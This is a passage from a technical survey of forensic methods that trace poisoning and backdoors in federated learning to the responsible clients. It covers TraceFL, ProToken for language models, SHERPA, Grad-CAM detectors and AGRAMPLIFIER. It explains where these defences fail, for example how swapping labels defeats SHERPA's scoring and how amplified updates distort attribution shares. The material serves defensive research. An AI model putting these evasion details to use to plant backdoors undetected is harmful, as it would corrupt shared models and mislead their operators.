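FLForensics follows a client's influence through many rounds, while *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) divides the model's answer among the clients whose models the server averaged in a single round. Under FedAvg, a neuron's weights are the weighted mean of the clients' weights. The neuron multiplies its inputs by these weights and adds up the results, so the sum splits exactly into one part per client, and TraceFL relies on this split.

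Suppose a neuron receives the inputs (1, 2) and two clients count equally. If the first client's weights are (0.2, 0.1) and the second's are (0.6, 0.9), their parts are 0.2 and 1.2, and the neuron's sum is 1.4. TraceFL then multiplies each part by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that neuron's output, so that neurons with little effect on the answer count for little:

client's contribution to a neuron = gradient × client's weight in the average × ⟨client's neuron weights, neuron's inputs⟩

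It sums these contributions across the network, giving later layers more weight, and converts the totals into shares that add up to 1. It identifies the client with the largest share as the most responsible.

TraceFL's reported accuracy of 99% comes from two kinds of test. When the model's prediction was correct, Gill and colleagues counted a result as right if the top-ranked client had any training examples of the predicted label, and the average was 99.1% across image and text classifiers. In most of these tests, ten clients took part in each round and several could hold the same label, so a random choice would often have been right. The result therefore does not show that the top-ranked client contributed most.

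The second test is closer to finding a faulty client. One of ten clients had flipped one label in its training data, and TraceFL identified that client from the model's wrong answers 99.3% of the time on average over 18 settings. FedDebug, an earlier method that looks for clients with unusual neuron activity, averaged 32% on the image datasets. TraceFL took 3.7 seconds per investigation, compared with 1.1 for FedDebug.

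None of these clients amplified their updates. Amplification would probably make a client stand out more, since every client in a round starts from the same global model and only the updates differ. But it would distort the shares. If one of ten clients has a total 3 points above the others, its share is 69%. If that lead comes entirely from its update and the client doubles the update, the lead grows to 6 points and the share to 98%. A longer update can therefore raise the share without any new evidence about the client's data, although Gill and colleagues suggest reading the share as a level of confidence.

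TraceFL is also limited by its focus on one round. Once the server has averaged a backdoor into the global model, every client in the next round starts from a model that contains it. Tracing that later round may not identify the client that planted the backdoor.

Language models need a different version because each answer consists of many tokens. In *ProToken*, Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026) compute each client's contribution to every token and add up the results, using only some of the later layers to save computation. They tested the method by planting backdoors in chosen clients' data, so that they knew which clients were responsible, and tracing the resulting answers. Accuracy averaged 98.6% over 16 combinations of model and subject area, and stayed above 92% with 55 clients.

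### Comparing what clients' models rely on

Feature attribution estimates which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, a model relies on for its answer. By itself it does not connect the global model's answer to any client, but a server can run the same input through every client's model and look for models that rely on unusual features.

*SHERPA*, by Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, does this with SHAP, a method that applies Shapley values to features instead of clients. For each client's model, the server computes how much every pixel contributes to the score of every label. With ten digits, each client has ten lists of pixel contributions. The server clusters all the lists with HDBSCAN. Honest clients' lists for the digit 3 should fall into one cluster, so a cluster that mixes lists for different digits is suspicious. Every client with a list in a mixed cluster gets a point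 for it, and the server excludes clients whose points reach the average.

This works well when attackers assign labels at random. Suppose three of ten clients do so and all their lists fall in one mixed cluster. Each of the three gets ten points and the honest clients get none, so the average is 3 and the server excludes the three attackers. The method can work even when most clients are malicious.

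If the three clients instead swap the labels 1 and 7, their lists for 7 join the honest clients' lists for 1, and their lists for 1 join the honest clients' lists for 7. Both clusters are now mixed. The published rule gives points to everyone in a mixed cluster, so all ten clients get two points and the scores can't separate the three from the rest. A server could avoid this by giving points only to the minority in each mixed cluster, but it would then depend on an honest majority.

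The detection tests used random labels, with half of 20 clients malicious:

| SHERPA's results (%) | Malicious clients detected | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92 | 6 |
| NSL-KDD (network attacks) | 98 | 24.4 |
| 5G-NIDD (network attacks) | 86 | 16.4 |

In a separate comparison on MNIST with 80% of clients malicious, SHERPA classified 98% of clients correctly and Krum 60%. When there are few labels, accuracy depends on the number of inputs. On face photographs with two labels, it rose from 56% with one input to 94% with five. A round with 20 clients took about 16 seconds on MNIST, far longer than computing norms takes.

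Sandeepa and colleagues argue that a server should examine a model's behaviour because very different parameters can produce the same answers. For example, a two-layer model that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again gives the same output if its weights are changed to 10 and 0.1. But the server averages the parameters, and the average of these two models has weights of 5.5 and 0.55, so its output is about three times too large. A client's model can therefore behave normally by itself and still damage the global model. SHERPA's experiments did not include amplified updates, and a server that used SHERPA would still need a norm check.

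Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning Using Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping*, compare heat maps. The server runs one test image through each client's model and uses Grad-CAM to show which regions raise the score of the chosen label. Grad-CAM weights the patterns found by the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, learns to reproduce all the heat maps. The server flags a client if

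reconstruction error > mean error + α × standard deviation of the errors

The choice of α matters when there are few clients. The experiments had 18 honest clients and two malicious ones. If the two malicious maps have the same large error and the honest maps have almost none, the malicious errors lie only three standard deviations above the mean. With α at 3 or more, the server would miss both.

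Zheng and colleagues tested their method against attackers that kept their updates close to honest ones, the opposite of heavy amplification. The global model reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than with Multi-Krum or an outlier detector. They did not report how many malicious clients the method found or how many honest ones it flagged.

### AGRAMPLIFIER and the tests with amplified updates

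In *AGRAMPLIFIER*, the server does the amplifying. It extracts the most informative parts of each update so that malicious and honest updates look more different. Gong and colleagues offer two ways to do this. The first divides the update into small patches and keeps the largest value in each. The second runs a few clean examples through each client's model, uses Grad-CAM's weights to find the most important patterns in the last convolutional layer, and keeps only the gradients for those patterns. The server then applies an existing detector or robust rule to the shortened updates.

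Unlike the other two methods that use feature attribution, this one was tested against amplified updates. The test used 50 clients, 30% of them malicious, and in one attack the malicious clients multiplied their backdoor updates by 50. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 94.4% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. The table shows its success rate with each of four defences. The first two keep clients whose updates have many close neighbours, and the third rejects updates that worsen the loss or error on validation data.

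| Backdoor success on CIFAR-10 (%) | Defence alone | With the largest value per patch | With Grad-CAM selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours by cosine similarity | 17.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Neighbours by Euclidean distance | 14.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Rejection by loss and error | 49.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| FLTrust | 12.3 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

The patch method can also make a defence worse. On a dataset of hospital records, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 35.6% to 63.8% with FLTrust, and from 11.2% to 33.1% with cosine similarity. One possible reason is that the method keeps the largest value in each patch, not the value furthest from zero. A patch containing 0.1, −4, 0.2 and 0 becomes 0.2, which discards −4, the most unusual entry.

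Gong and colleagues measured backdoor success, not how many clients the server correctly identified. They also did not compare AGRAMPLIFIER with a plain norm check, which would probably have flagged updates multiplied by 50. The results therefore support AGRAMPLIFIER as protection for the model, but they do not show that it identifies amplifying clients better than a simpler test.

| Method | What the researchers tested | Amplified updates |
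|---|---|---|
| FLForensics | Backdoors with and without triggers | Factors up to 40, but rescaling cancels them before scoring |
| TraceFL | Label tracing, and one client with a flipped label | None |
| SHERPA | Wrong labels | None |
| Grad-CAM with an autoencoder | Tampered updates close to honest ones | None |
| AGRAMPLIFIER | Tampered updates, wrong labels and backdoors | A factor of 50 |

### The cost of keeping updates

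To investigate later, the server's operator has to decide in advance what to store. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that studies which trace wrong answers to federated clients typically assume the server kept gradient information during training. This takes storage of roughly the model's size times the number of clients per checkpoint times the number of checkpoints.

For CIFAR-10, FLForensics stored 150 checkpoints with 100 clients each, which took 15.2 GB. This is manageable because the model had only about 270,000 parameters. The same records for the 1.2-billion-parameter language model trained with Gauntlet would take about 70 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. Saving fewer checkpoints reduces the storage needed. FLForensics still made no mistakes with 50 checkpoints, but with ten it flagged three of the 80 honest clients.

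The server can also store less of each update. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) keeps only gradients of the final layer, or random projections, which shorten a vector while roughly preserving its inner products. It was designed for a system in which several servers jointly train the model on encrypted data. Data owners in that system send no updates, so they cannot amplify them, but a federated server could compress its clients' updates in the same way. The server should save each update's original norm separately, which takes one number per update.

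The privacy risk is harder to reduce. Stored updates can reveal training data long after a client has left the system. Jia and colleagues argue that checkpoints add no risk if an attacker controls the server from the start, because the attacker could save the updates anyway, but they accept that checkpoints add risk if someone breaks in after training. The server can limit that risk by deleting old checkpoints on a fixed date. In UTrace, the organisations that own the model each hold only a share of the records, so none of them can read the records alone.

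FLForensics, as published, cannot be used with secure aggregation because the server never receives individual updates. Clients could keep encrypted copies of their updates for a later investigation, but they would have to commit to those copies during training. Otherwise, a malicious client could replace its copy with a harmless one.

### Evidence for excluding a client

Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner. A high score from one wrong answer should therefore lead to an investigation rather than exclusion. When attackers are few, most accusations may be false. For example, at the rates in the Sentiment140 test with a factor of 1, a server with one attacker among 100 clients would flag that attacker and two or three honest clients.

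The server should also check the reported input, because someone could choose or construct it to incriminate a particular client. UTrace assumes that the people who report errors are honest, and Jia and colleagues leave deliberately constructed inputs to future work. The server should therefore confirm that the deployed model gives the reported answer and repeat the analysis with several related inputs. It should also use several real examples of the target label as non-target inputs, in case an honest client has many such examples.

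The strongest test is to retrain the model without the suspected clients. Jia and colleagues did this for the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, removing the clients that FLForensics had flagged. Retraining cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, while accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. Such a result supports the conclusion that the group was responsible, but doesn't show that every member was. The server could then add the suspects back one at a time and see whether the wrong prediction returns.

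Removing one suspect at a time from the full group would be less reliable because, like leave-one-out scores, it can miss clients whose data overlap. Rose and colleagues show that it can fail when just two owners hold the same poisoned examples.

A client can cause a wrong prediction without amplifying its updates, so accusing it of amplification requires separate evidence. The server's operator should have the original norms of the updates and show that the client's were repeatedly several times larger than other clients', after accounting for prescribed training settings and unusual data. Excluding the client is reasonable if the same updates also contributed strongly to a confirmed backdoor and the backdoor disappears when they are removed. If a client's norms are ordinary but its labels are wrong, as with a hospital that has a data-entry fault, it may only need to correct its records.

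To combine evidence from many rounds, the server must be able to recognize each client from one round to the next, though it does not need the client's real name. *FedTrident* (2026), a system for vehicles that classify road conditions, uses pseudonyms that let the server link a vehicle's updates across rounds. It lowers the ratings of suspected vehicles over time, blacklists those it flags as malicious, and then repairs the global model.
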